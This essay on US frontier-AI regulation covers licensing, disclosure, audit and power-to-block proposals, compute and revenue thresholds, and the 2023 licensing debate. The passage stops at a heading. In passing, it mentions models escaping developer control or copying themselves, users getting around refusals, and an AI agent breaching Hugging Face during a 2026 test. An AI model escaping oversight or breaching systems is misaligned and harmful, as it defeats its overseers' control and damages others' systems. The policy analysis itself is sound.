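# Positions on licensing, disclosure and safety commitments for frontier AI developers

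## What licensing, disclosure and safety commitments would require

Frontier AI regulation consists of the laws, proposals and company promises that deal with frontier models. These are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. A frontier developer is a company that trains one. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, put the number of frontier developers in the United States at five to ten.

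Legal texts use several terms for roughly what "frontier model" means. In *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, the Institute for Law & AI lists "dual-use foundation models" in a US executive order and "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" in the European Union's AI Act, and warns that the terms are not synonyms.

Most of the argument concerns rare but very large harms. SB 53, California's 2025 disclosure law, defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also have a listed cause, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from its developer's control. Later bills have largely copied this definition.

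Since 2023, companies, legislators and advocacy groups have disagreed about who should decide whether a model is safe enough to release. Their proposals use five instruments, often together.

| Instrument | Who decides | When |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitment | The company | Before release, under rules it can rewrite |
| Mandatory disclosure | The company, though a statute fixes what it must publish | Publication comes at or before release |
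| Compulsory audit | The company decides on release; an outside auditor judges its conduct | On a schedule, possibly after release |
| Power to block | A government official or a judge | On evidence of a defined danger or violation |
| Licence | A public authority | Before training or release |

### One release under five rules

Suppose a company called Harrow, large enough to fall under every rule below, has finished a new model. The company's own tests show the model can carry out parts of a cyberattack unaided. Engineers have added safeguards that some of them think are too weak, and the launch is three weeks away.

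Harrow's published safety framework is a voluntary commitment. It states which severe risks the company tests for, which results trigger action, and what the company will then do. In it, Harrow promises to hold back a model like this one until the safeguards pass a further test. Harrow's managers judge whether they have kept the promise, and they can amend the document the night before the launch. Nobody outside the company can stop them, though breaking the promise would bring bad press, lost customers and perhaps some resignations. The accord that six technology chief executives signed with President Trump in September 2026 is the same kind of commitment. According to *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026), it focuses largely on voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety.

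Mandatory disclosure changes what the public knows. California's SB 53, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires Harrow to publish its framework and, by launch day, a summary of its risk assessments and their results. Harrow may report that the model has worrying skills and release it anyway, and the statute gives the state no power to halt the launch. The statute makes a large developer's framework legally binding, but Harrow writes the framework and can revise it if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. If Harrow refuses to publish, the state attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just above the law's $500 million revenue threshold.

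A compulsory audit gives an outsider access to Harrow's records. The main example is the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a large developer to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it has followed its own framework, and neither party could hold a financial interest in the other. Because the audit is annual, Harrow's model could be in use for months before the auditor examines it. A bad finding would embarrass the company and give officials evidence, but the auditor could not stop a release. For refusing the audit, the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day, or as much as $365 million over a year for a single violation.

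Under the same bill, Harrow still needs nobody's permission to launch, but the Secretary of Commerce can suspend the model's development, release or internal use after finding in writing that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order lapses after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary makes a fresh finding. Harrow can demand a hearing, at which the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court. Violating an order carries a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful violation is a crime. Other versions give officials less power. Anthropic's own draft bill, as Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes it, would let the Commerce Department act only by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt the model.

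A licence requirement would make Harrow wait for permission before releasing a model. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act as a framework that has not yet been introduced as a bill. The Act would require a company worth $1 billion or more to obtain a charter from Congress and renew it every ten years. High-risk systems would also need federal approval before release. Harrow would commit an offence by launching one without approval, even if the model never hurt anyone.

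A developer that needs a licence cannot release a model until the government approves it, whereas under a power to block it can release the model unless the government intervenes. The two therefore differ in practice when an agency fails to act because it is slow, understaffed or unsure. People who fear an irreversible accident tend to prefer licences for this reason, and people who fear a slow or politicised regulator tend to prefer almost any alternative.

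Few proposals rely on a single instrument. The outline of the SAFE AI Act, which three House members published in November 2026, combines safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and a "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Licensing requirements may also apply to organizations other than developers. The FRONTIER Act would license the independent verification organizations that assess the very largest developers, but would not require the developers themselves to hold a licence.

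### Which companies a rule covers

Most drafts start from training compute, the total amount of calculation used to make a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers with decimal places. The measure is a total count of operations, not operations per second. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each sustaining 10^15 operations a second, would take a million seconds, or about twelve days, to reach 10^26 FLOP.

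Legislators like training compute as a measure for practical reasons. Georgetown University's CSET notes in *Regulating the AI Frontier* that compute correlates strongly with capability for a given type of model, is fairly easy to define and verify, and is expensive enough that a threshold automatically exempts small developers. A company can also work out in advance whether it will cross the threshold.

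Many drafts add a financial threshold, usually based on annual revenue or research spending, to exempt universities and start-ups. Another approach is to measure capability directly. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and keep it current. CAISI is the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models by agreement with developers.

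These choices can put the same company inside one rule and outside another. Take a developer with a model trained on 3×10^25 FLOP and $600 million of annual AI revenue. In its *Advanced AI Framework* of June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed to cover companies that pass two tests:

- They develop models requiring more than 10^25 FLOP.
- Their annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million, or their yearly spending on AI research and development exceeds $1 billion.

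The proposal covers the developer in this example, regardless of its research budget, because it has three times the required compute and meets the revenue threshold.

SB 53 sets its compute threshold at 10^26 FLOP, and the example's model reaches only 30% of that. The model is therefore not a "frontier model" under California law, the company is not a "frontier developer", and the act's disclosure rules don't apply to it. The company's revenue exceeds the statute's $500 million threshold, but that threshold only separates large frontier developers from smaller ones. The company could become a frontier developer without training a new model, because the statute counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) towards the total. It would cross the compute threshold if it used more than another 7×10^25 FLOP on the existing model.

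California's rule also covers some developers that Anthropic's proposal would not, so neither is simply broader than the other. California would require a start-up with a 2×10^26 FLOP model, $100 million in revenue and $400 million in research spending to issue a basic report on each new model and give notice of serious incidents. Anthropic's proposal would not cover that start-up at all.

Thresholds can also become outdated. Anthropic concedes that the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall over time. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would let officials raise its compute, revenue and spending thresholds but never lower them, so they could not extend the law to dangerous models developed with less compute or money. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, lets the European Commission amend its thresholds to reflect gains in efficiency.

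### Regulating the company instead of the model

Dean Ball, writing before he joined the White House science office, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor, think a compute threshold is the wrong trigger for regulation. They propose entity-based regulation, which applies to a company based on its overall characteristics and activities. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

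Part of their case is that training compute has become a worse guide to capability. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that improves its answers by computing for longer after the user asks a question. A training threshold does not count that extra computation. The smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, though it was almost certainly trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) adds that while progress came from ever larger training runs, regulators could roughly predict the next advance by watching chips and energy.

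Measuring training compute is also hard. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include the compute used to generate artificial training data, or a failed training run that the company restarts. SB 53 settles how to count reinforcement learning but leaves other questions open, and companies would have a reason to choose whichever answers kept them under the threshold.

Their strongest point is probably that some dangers are not specific to any one model. A company may guard a valuable algorithm badly, fail to screen an employee who intends sabotage, or use a model internally without releasing it. In the summer of 2026, an agent built on OpenAI models breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software, during an internal test that used an unreleased model. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill that followed within days, covers only systems offered to third parties and excludes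 incidents in structured testing, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out. A rule that applied to the company could cover such conduct if its duties extended to internal use.

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that regulating a model only after it shows a dangerous capability would give developers a reason not to look for one, since a careful test could subject them to regulation. They prefer to have large developers report their findings at regular intervals, which also avoids arguments over when an updated model counts as a new one.

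The main objection to a spending trigger is that it would miss dangerous models from developers that spend less. If a company well behind the frontier could build a system that helps an amateur make a biological weapon, a $1 billion threshold would not cover it. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the largest developers would still pose distinctive risks and need their own rules, but they admit that they "do not have any very good answer" for the rest. The objection seems right, but it applies almost equally to a high compute threshold, and the legislature acknowledges in its SB 53 findings that smaller companies may one day need further legislation. The concern that companies would split their spending among subsidiaries looks easier to handle, because banking and labour law already treat companies under common control as one.

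Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a range of requirements that the company-based approach could impose, from simple disclosure to the site licences and constant inspection used for nuclear power. They say that some meaningful transparency rule seems warranted, but endorse nothing more specific.

### The groups in the debate

The large closed-model companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, sell access to their leading models and keep the weights (the numbers that training produces) on servers they control. Strict rules would cost them money and could delay launches. The companies could also benefit, because a fixed compliance cost burdens smaller rivals more and one federal law would be simpler to follow than many state laws. Critics of any rule these companies support therefore allege regulatory capture.

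Open-weight companies such as China's DeepSeek let anyone download their models' weights, as Meta did with Llama. Companies cannot recall weights that thousands of people have copied, even if ordered to, so licences and shutdown duties threaten this business model far more than a duty to publish test results does.

Investors hold shares in frontier developers and in the start-ups that hope to overtake them. Licensing might protect their investment in the developers but ruin their investment in the start-ups, so they care a great deal about where the thresholds are set. Business opinion varies, though. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Leadership Now Project, a business leaders' group, wants government to have authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

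Safety groups want binding limits on catastrophic risk, and they would lose most from a weak federal law that displaces stronger state ones. The California Legislature's bill analysis (2025) lists two of them, Encode and the Secure AI Project, among the sponsors of SB 53. After a federal draft in June 2026 proposed preempting state laws for three years, a safety group complained that it did too little, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Organisations that evaluate models also stand to gain paying customers from an audit law.

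Civil-rights and consumer groups worry more about harms that already occur, such as discrimination in hiring or lending, which the usual definition of catastrophic risk excludes. A frontier law offers them little direct benefit, and a broad federal preemption clause could remove state protections they already have.

Market-oriented think tanks do not sell AI models, but they stand to gain or lose influence over how far the state directs a new industry. They generally argue that heavy rules slow innovation and entrench incumbents, though they do not always deny the danger. The Cato Institute, for example, calls the cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks "very much real" while describing existing government institutions as poorly equipped to evaluate them. Lawfare has set out in some detail one answer to that problem, a government-supervised industry body whose rules would bind every frontier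 developer. Critics expect that the industry would capture this body or that its rules would stifle the industry.

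## The licensing proposals of 2023 and the case against them

OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model, in March 2023. About a week later the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not. Prominent technology executives and computer scientists signed it, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman calls for increased AI regulation in Senate hearing* (2023).

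No leading laboratory paused in response to the letter, but licensing looked moderate beside the pause it proposed. A licence lets a company proceed once it has satisfied a regulator, while the pause would have stopped every developer above the threshold, however careful.

### What Altman asked the Senate for

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. The other witnesses were Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who had backed the pause. Altman requested licensing cautiously in his written testimony and more firmly when he spoke.

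Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, wrote that the government "should consider a combination of licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a capability threshold. Companies would test their models internally and externally before release and publish the results. Experts from many organisations would write the standards and keep them current. Because of the "or", Congress could arguably have set up a register alone and stayed within the spirit of the text. A register would only require developers to tell the government what they are building.

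He went further under questioning, as the official record, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037*, makes clear. Senator Lindsey Graham, a Republican, pointed out that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a licence, and asked whether OpenAI's tools should need one too. Altman said yes, and agreed that the agency issuing the licence should be able to take it away. When Senator John Kennedy, another Republican, asked the witnesses for two or three specific reforms, Altman named these:

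- A new agency would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities, and could revoke the licence.
- Safety standards would include specific tests that a model must pass before deployment, for example whether it can copy itself and escape onto outside computers.
- Independent experts, from neither the company nor the agency, would audit whether the model met those standards.

Altman also limited his request. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that he had in mind models built as developers approached artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that roughly matches people across most intellectual work, rather than the models of 2023. Senator Jon Ossoff asked how a law could define the models it covered. Altman said a compute threshold would be easiest, though it would have to change over time and might have to fall as algorithms improved. He preferred a threshold based on capability, such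 as the ability to manipulate people's beliefs or to help create new biological agents. Less capable models from start-ups, researchers and open-source projects would face lighter rules.

With those limits, the offer committed OpenAI to less than it seemed to. The company was volunteering for a licence on products it had not yet built, above a threshold nobody had defined. It may still have made the offer in good faith, since a person who believes the danger lies in future systems would ask for that timing. But the details that would determine how much a licence restricted OpenAI were all undecided.

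Five weeks later, Altman (2023) took a firmer position in *Questions for the Record*, his written replies to senators' follow-up questions. OpenAI now supported "registration, disclosure, and licensing requirements" for future generations of the most capable models. Licence holders could have to assess risks before deployment and adopt state-of-the-art security. He conceded that nobody had settled how to define the models or how to avoid burdening smaller firms.

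On 22 May, OpenAI also called for an international authority that could inspect the most powerful systems, require audits and restrict how widely developers deployed them, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The authority would deal with existential risk and leave other questions, such as speech, to each country.

### The other proposals of that year

Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, published a blueprint called *Governing AI* on 25 May. The company proposed licensing powerful models and the data centres used to train and run them, and creating a new agency to administer the rules (Fortune, 2023). GeekWire's *How can humanity reap AI's rewards and minimize its risks?* lists model licensing under the third of the blueprint's five points. The model licence would have involved advance notice of large training runs, risk assessments, and testing by internal and external experts before release.

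Microsoft explained the data-centre licence most fully for AI that controls critical infrastructure. If an electricity company used an AI system to balance supply across its grid, the developer would have to build in a "safety brake", a way to disengage the system when it behaves in unintended ways. The electricity company would have to test the system and show that people stayed in control. The system would also have to run in a licensed data centre, whose operator could step in if the developer's brake failed.

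Microsoft had a commercial interest in this design because it rents out data centres and could obtain such a licence more easily than most companies. It answered that other infrastructure companies could build and license their own facilities. That was possible in principle, but few of them could have matched Microsoft's resources.

In September Senator Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, and Senator Josh Hawley, its senior Republican, published a short framework for legislation. They proposed an independent oversight body that would license companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, a company would have to manage risks, test models before deployment, control its training data and report incidents. The body could audit applicants, and its staff would have to follow strict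 conflict-of-interest rules.

The senators gave GPT-4 as an example of the models they meant, so their licence, unlike Altman's, would have applied to products already on sale. Microsoft's president, Smith (2023), still endorsed the framework in *Developing and deploying AI responsibly*, telling the subcommittee that the licensing plan struck a sensible balance but that many important details remained. Congress did not enact the framework.

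Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, testified before the same subcommittee on 25 July. He warned that within two or three years AI might supply the knowledge that less skilled people lacked to make biological weapons. He said new models should have to pass a rigorous set of safety tests during development and before release, and compared them to aircraft, a comparison repeated in the testing proposals of June 2026. He did not explicitly ask for a licensing agency, but somebody has to decide who passes a compulsory test, and if a public authority decides before release, the developer is in much the same position as a licence applicant.

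Amodei acknowledged more openly than most that the tests did not yet work well enough, because a tester could examine only a small part of what a model might do. He urged Congress to fund better measurement at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards laboratory. A licence based on poor tests might reassure the public without making people much safer.

IBM's Montgomery asked instead for what she called precision regulation. *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate ‘increasingly powerful’ A.I. systems* (O'Brien, 2023) quotes her as asking for rules on "the deployment of AI in specific use-cases, not regulating the technology itself". Under this approach, an AI system that screens job applicants would face strict rules and one that suggests restaurants would face few or none, even if both ran on the same model. She told Graham that no new agency was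 necessary because existing regulators could act sooner. But when he asked about licences, she said they might suit some tools, and she later agreed with Senator Cory Booker that she could imagine a need for a specialised agency.

Google also disagreed with OpenAI. In comments to the Commerce Department in June, the company rejected a "Department of AI" in favour of a hub-and-spoke arrangement in which NIST would supply technical expertise and the regulators of banking, medicine and other sectors would apply it in fields they already understood. A bank supervisor, for instance, knows far more about wrongful loan refusals than a new AI agency would.

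Rules on uses fit harms that occur in a known setting, but they fit general-purpose models less well. Hirono pointed out to Montgomery that the same tool could write a joke or help with election fraud. A law addressed to hospitals and banks would not cover a user at home who asks a chatbot for help with a pathogen, or a model that causes damage inside the developer's own laboratory. IBM and Google had a good answer for most of the harms that senators raised that day, but not for the ones that led Altman and Amodei to ask for testing before release.

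### The argument of *Frontier AI Regulation*

*Frontier AI Regulation*, published in July 2023 by Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues, made the fullest case for treating frontier models separately. Its 24 authors came from universities, research institutes, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They stated that authorship did not mean they agreed with every claim or that their employers endorsed the paper.

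"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" begins its argument with the "unexpected capabilities problem". Developers can predict fairly well how a larger model will score on its basic training task, but not which skills it will acquire. Users then find more skills after release by phrasing requests differently or connecting the model to other software. A test before release can therefore miss a dangerous ability.

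The next problem is deployment safety. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding ways around the refusals. Many skills also have both good and bad uses. A model that can find flaws in software helps people repair it or attack it, so removing the skill would also remove the benefit.

The third problem is proliferation. Training a frontier model costs a great deal, but copying its weights costs almost nothing. A developer may publish the weights, a thief may steal them, or a competitor may soon build a similar model, and after that nobody can withdraw the original.

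The case for acting early depends on how these problems combine. If developers could always recall a model, they could release it, watch for trouble and correct their mistakes, as most software companies do, but they cannot recall a model that has proliferated. This would matter less if tests were reliable, but unexpected capabilities make them unreliable. Regulators who wait for proof of danger may therefore get it too late to do much about it.

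Researchers have disputed the first step. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many apparently sudden jumps come from how researchers score a test. For example, a test might ask for a sum with a five-digit answer and mark it correct only if all five digits are right. If a model's accuracy on each digit improves steadily from 50% to 90%, and errors on different digits are independent, its score rises from about 3% (0.5^5) to about 59% (0.9^5). Steady improvement in the skill therefore appears as a jump in the score. This is a fair criticism of the claim that capabilities are inherently unpredictable, but it is of limited help to regulators because many dangerous tasks are also all-or-nothing. An intrusion that needs five successful steps, for example, fails if any one of them fails.

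Anderljung and colleagues then set out three building blocks for regulation. The first is a process for writing safety standards that involves experts from outside the industry. The second is registration and reporting, so that officials can see what developers are training and the results of their tests. The third is a way to make developers comply. As initial standards they suggest risk assessments before deployment, outside scrutiny of the model, release decisions that depend on the assessed risk, and monitoring after deployment. They offer 10^26 FLOP as one possible threshold for identifying the models covered, the number California later used in SB 53.

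Licensing appears only in the third block, as one option. Developers might instead certify their own compliance, or a supervisory authority might investigate and fine them after a breach. A licence would prevent violations instead of punishing them. The paper described licensing as justified only for the highest-risk activities, where other methods looked inadequate, and warned that imposing it on the systems of 2023 could be excessive. It also distinguished a licence to deploy from a licence to develop. A deployment licence resembles approvals in other industries and is easier to defend, but it would not prevent the theft of a model still in the laboratory.

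The paper firmly supports standards and reporting, and says that self-regulation will probably not be enough. It supports licensing only conditionally, as a step governments may need if the risks grow. OpenAI's chief executive, for whom several of the paper's authors worked, had gone further than the paper in his spoken answers.

### Drug approval as a model

Marcus told the senators that he leaned towards the approach of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a new medicine may go on sale in the United States. A company would have to make a "safety case", an evidence-based argument that its model's benefits outweigh its harms, and qualified outsiders would examine that case. He wanted the AI regulator to keep monitoring models after release and to have the power to recall them.

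In *Safe before Sale* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research institute in London, studied how the FDA oversees medicines and high-risk medical devices. It found that the agency's strength comes from oversight throughout a product's life rather than from a single final decision. The FDA talks to a manufacturer early, reviews evidence at several stages, can demand more of it, and continues to collect reports of harm once patients use the product. The burden of proof is on the manufacturer, and industry fees help pay for the scrutiny. The institute recommended similar approval gates for foundation models (models on which other companies build many products), with access for regulators and independent evaluators.

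Licensing is attractive because it moves the burden of proof to the company, so missing evidence of safety delays the company. When officials must prove danger instead, they depend on information the company holds, and a company that tests less gives them less to act on.

The comparison with drug approval is weakest on what a developer would have to prove. The FDA approves a drug for a stated condition, at a stated dose, after trials in patients who have that condition. A general-purpose model has no equivalent, because people use it to write software, seek medical advice and draft speeches, and no trial covers all of that. A narrower test seems workable. The developer would show that its model does not give serious help with a short list of catastrophic acts. But the agency would then be certifying only that the model lacks certain dangers, and officials would have to make sure nobody mistook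 that for a general assurance of safety.

### Would the licensed companies capture the regulator?

Altman's request immediately made some people suspicious. Afif Khoury, who ran a marketing technology company, told SiliconANGLE that Altman was acting early so that OpenAI and Microsoft could shape the rules. At the hearing, Marcus warned of regulation that achieves nothing except to "keep out the little players".

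Guha, Lawrence, Gailmard and colleagues (2024) developed the concern in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, which assesses disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing in turn. The title refers to a mismatch between a rule's purpose and its effect. A licence meant to protect the public may reduce competition instead, because incumbents can afford the application and newcomers may not. They add that a licensing agency needs agreed measures of safety, which the field did not have, and expertise, which was mostly in the companies.

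If preparing a licence application cost a hypothetical $10 million, a company spending $1 billion on a model would pay an extra 1%, and a start-up spending $50 million would pay an extra 20%. The start-up's investors would also have to accept that the agency might refuse the application.

Control over expertise may be the more serious route to capture. Kennedy asked for the dangerous-capability tests, and Altman promised to send them. Altman also offered to recommend people when Kennedy asked whether anybody was qualified to run the new agency. Neither answer was improper, and in 2023 the senators had few better places to ask. But an agency that took its tests and its first staff from OpenAI would have started with OpenAI's view of the problem. Blumenthal, a former state attorney general, told the witnesses that "you guys will run circles around" a new agency unless Congress gave it money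 and scientific expertise.

Altman replied that the burden should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading developers, not on start-ups. A high threshold protects companies that remain small, but it does less for one that wants to overtake OpenAI, because that company must eventually cross the same threshold with less money and no record with the agency.

A better reply to the capture objection is that without a regulator, the companies write their own safety rules and judge their own compliance, which gives them more control than even a badly captured agency would. Congress can also make capture harder through conflict-of-interest rules, public funding and a right for outsiders to challenge decisions. On this view, the risk of capture is a reason to design the agency carefully, and perhaps to begin with reporting requirements so that officials can learn before they have the power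 to refuse licenses.

That seems right, but a licence would still be a barrier to entry. How much this matters depends on how many companies could realistically enter the market. A licence would exclude few more companies if training costs already exclude nearly everyone, but it could keep out newcomers if a cheaper method would otherwise let them compete.

In May 2025 Altman told senators that prior government approval would be "disastrous", as Tech Brew (2025) reported, and Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, describes him and Microsoft's president urging a hands-off approach. If OpenAI had expected a licence to protect it from competitors, it gave up that protection rather easily, which makes the simplest version of the capture story less likely. Capture itself is no less likely, since a company that dislikes a licence has just as much reason to influence the agency that issues it.

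### Can a licence survive cheaper training?

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, made a practical objection in *Licensing Is Neither Feasible Nor Effective for Addressing AI Risks* (2023). A licence protects the public only if people without one cannot build the same thing. In 2023 a frontier model needed thousands of scarce chips, so a government could hope to find every developer. But chips improve, researchers discover more efficient methods, and their findings spread. Smaller companies, and eventually small groups, will be able to train a model that only a giant company can train this year.

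If the compute needed for some dangerous capability halves every year, a model that needs 10^26 FLOP at first will need 10^25 after a little more than three years and 10^24 after less than seven. The agency can keep lowering its threshold, which would bring in universities and ordinary businesses, or it can leave the threshold alone and let models with the capability fall below it. Kapoor and Narayanan concluded that governments should spend their effort on defences where attacks would land, since these work no matter who built the model. Screening orders for synthetic DNA is one such defence.

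Supporters of licensing can accept all of this and reply that delay is useful. A new capability normally appears first in the largest and most expensive models. Licensing those models would let officials learn of a dangerous capability perhaps two or three years before it becomes cheap, and use the time to build the defences that Kapoor and Narayanan want. Altman argued at the hearing that rules on the largest projects could work even abroad, because the chip supply chain is narrow and the United States has power over the companies in it.

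Events since then have strengthened both sides. In December 2024 DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, which put the cost of the model's final training run at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. The model used 37 billion parameters for each token (a piece of a word) and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Multiplying the product of these numbers by six, a common way to estimate training compute, gives about 3.3×10^24 FLOP, roughly a thirtieth of the 10^26 threshold. In DeepSeek's own tests, the model performed about as well as that year's leading closed models.

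Yet the cost of leading the field rose. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman, Fattorini and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown about 2.4 times a year since 2016, or nearly fourteenfold every three years. Because reaching a given level of capability keeps getting cheaper, licensing has become worse at keeping a known capability out of the wrong hands. It still looks feasible as a way to examine a new capability before anyone else has it, though after o1 the trigger can no longer be training compute alone.

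### Open models and the concentration of power

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, replied directly to Anderljung and colleagues in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He compares a foundation model to a computer or a printing press. The maker cannot guarantee that every later user will behave well, so nobody who publishes weights could satisfy a rule that demands such a guarantee. Only companies that keep their models on their own servers could then obtain licences. Governments and those companies would use the full models, while everyone else received a restricted product. Howard argues that if AI becomes as powerful as the advocates of licensing expect, this imbalance would itself be dangerous. He prefers rules on harmful uses.

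Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, organised a joint statement along similar lines on 31 October 2023, just before Britain's international AI safety summit. The signatories, among them Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accepted that people can misuse open models but argued that the same is true of closed ones, that public scrutiny tends to make software safer, and that hurried regulation could concentrate power. LeCun was blunter in a Financial Times interview that month, accusing the leading companies of seeking regulatory capture in the name of safety.

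Meta's interest deserves the same attention as OpenAI's. It had released the weights of Llama 2 in July, and a licensing law might have prevented the next release. Its commitment to openness also had commercial limits, as Llama 2's terms required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask its permission.

When Booker asked Altman whether he worried about a few companies dominating AI, Altman said that this had dangers but also benefits, since a government would have fewer leading companies to watch. Such a concentration of companies is close to what Howard feared.

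The main answer to Howard is the proliferation problem described by Anderljung and colleagues. Scrutiny makes ordinary software safer because someone finds a flaw, the maker repairs it and users install the repair. Nobody can install a repair on copies of a model held by people who do not want it, and a user with the weights can often train the safeguards away. Licensing also need not end openness entirely. An agency could ask for evidence only above a capability threshold and let developers publish the weights of any model below it, which would have included every open model of 2023. As for concentration, a few companies already held the strongest models before any licensing, and a regulator with a right of access would at least reduce their secrecy.

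This reply works better against Mozilla's statement than against Howard's essay. Whoever has permission to build the most capable systems does gain power, and government inspection gives some of that power to the government, so a licence will do little to reassure someone who distrusts both developers and the government.

The change since 2023 in who publishes open models favours Howard and Meta. An American company released the most prominent open models that year, so an American law could have stopped the most important releases. Now that DeepSeek and other Chinese developers publish strong models, the same law might mainly move users from American open models to Chinese ones, and it would lose much of its protective value unless China adopted something similar.

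The other change weakens the case against licensing. In 2023, opponents could say that nobody had demonstrated a serious danger from frontier models. That position is hard to maintain for cyberattacks after the Hugging Face breach of 2026. The breach does not favor closed development, however, since OpenAI does not release the weights of its leading models.

### The cost to innovation

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has long argued for "permissionless innovation", the principle that people should be free to try new technologies unless someone shows a serious harm. He and Neil Chilson applied it to Altman's proposal in *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* (2023). They argue that requiring prior approval makes delay the default. Officials face hearings and bad press if they approve a harmful product, but little criticism if they delay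 a useful one, because the people it would have helped never learn of it. Agencies therefore tend to ask for more evidence than they need. Chilson and Thierer would rely instead on courts, consumer-protection law and existing regulators, which act when harm appears.

The objection is more serious for AI than for medicine because AI changes faster. If leading developers improve their models every six months and a review also takes six months, the public is always one generation behind. A version that fixes safety problems would have to wait for review like any other. Graham's opponents can also use his comparison with nuclear power, since many of them blame licensing for the small number of reactors the United States has built since the 1970s.

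The best answer also comes from the history of drug regulation. In 1960 and 1961 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly refused to approve the sedative thalidomide because she found the manufacturer's safety data inadequate. Thousands of children in other countries were born with severe defects after their mothers took it. Lawsuits later compensated some families but could not undo the injuries. The same reasoning applies with more force to an AI accident that could kill very large numbers of people, because no company could pay for the damage. A narrow licence would delay a handful of models a year and would not apply to the thousands of products that businesses build on existing models.

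How much a licensing law would reduce innovation depends heavily on how it is drafted. Giving the agency 60 days to decide and treating silence as approval would remove most of the delay, but also much of the protection, because an understaffed agency would let models through unexamined. The licence would then be close to a power to block. Thierer's objection is strong against an agency that copies the FDA's pace and scope but weaker against a short review of a few models, though he could reasonably reply that agencies seldom stay within the limits their founders intended.

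Altman himself had told the Senate in 2023 that regulation might slow American companies so much that China or another country moved ahead. DeepSeek's progress has made that risk more believable. Chilson and Thierer, however, were weighing actual benefits against harms that were then largely hypothetical. Even the Cato Institute, which shares most of Thierer's distrust of regulators, does not describe those harms as largely hypothetical now. The remaining dispute is over whether government is competent to judge such risks, and the charter and ban bills of autumn 2026 have revived it.

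## Voluntary safety commitments, July 2023 to February 2026

On 21 July 2023, while Congress was considering licensing plans, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight voluntary commitments at the White House. Four days later, Dario Amodei told senators that new models should have to pass safety tests. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, signed the commitments in September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

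### What the companies promised

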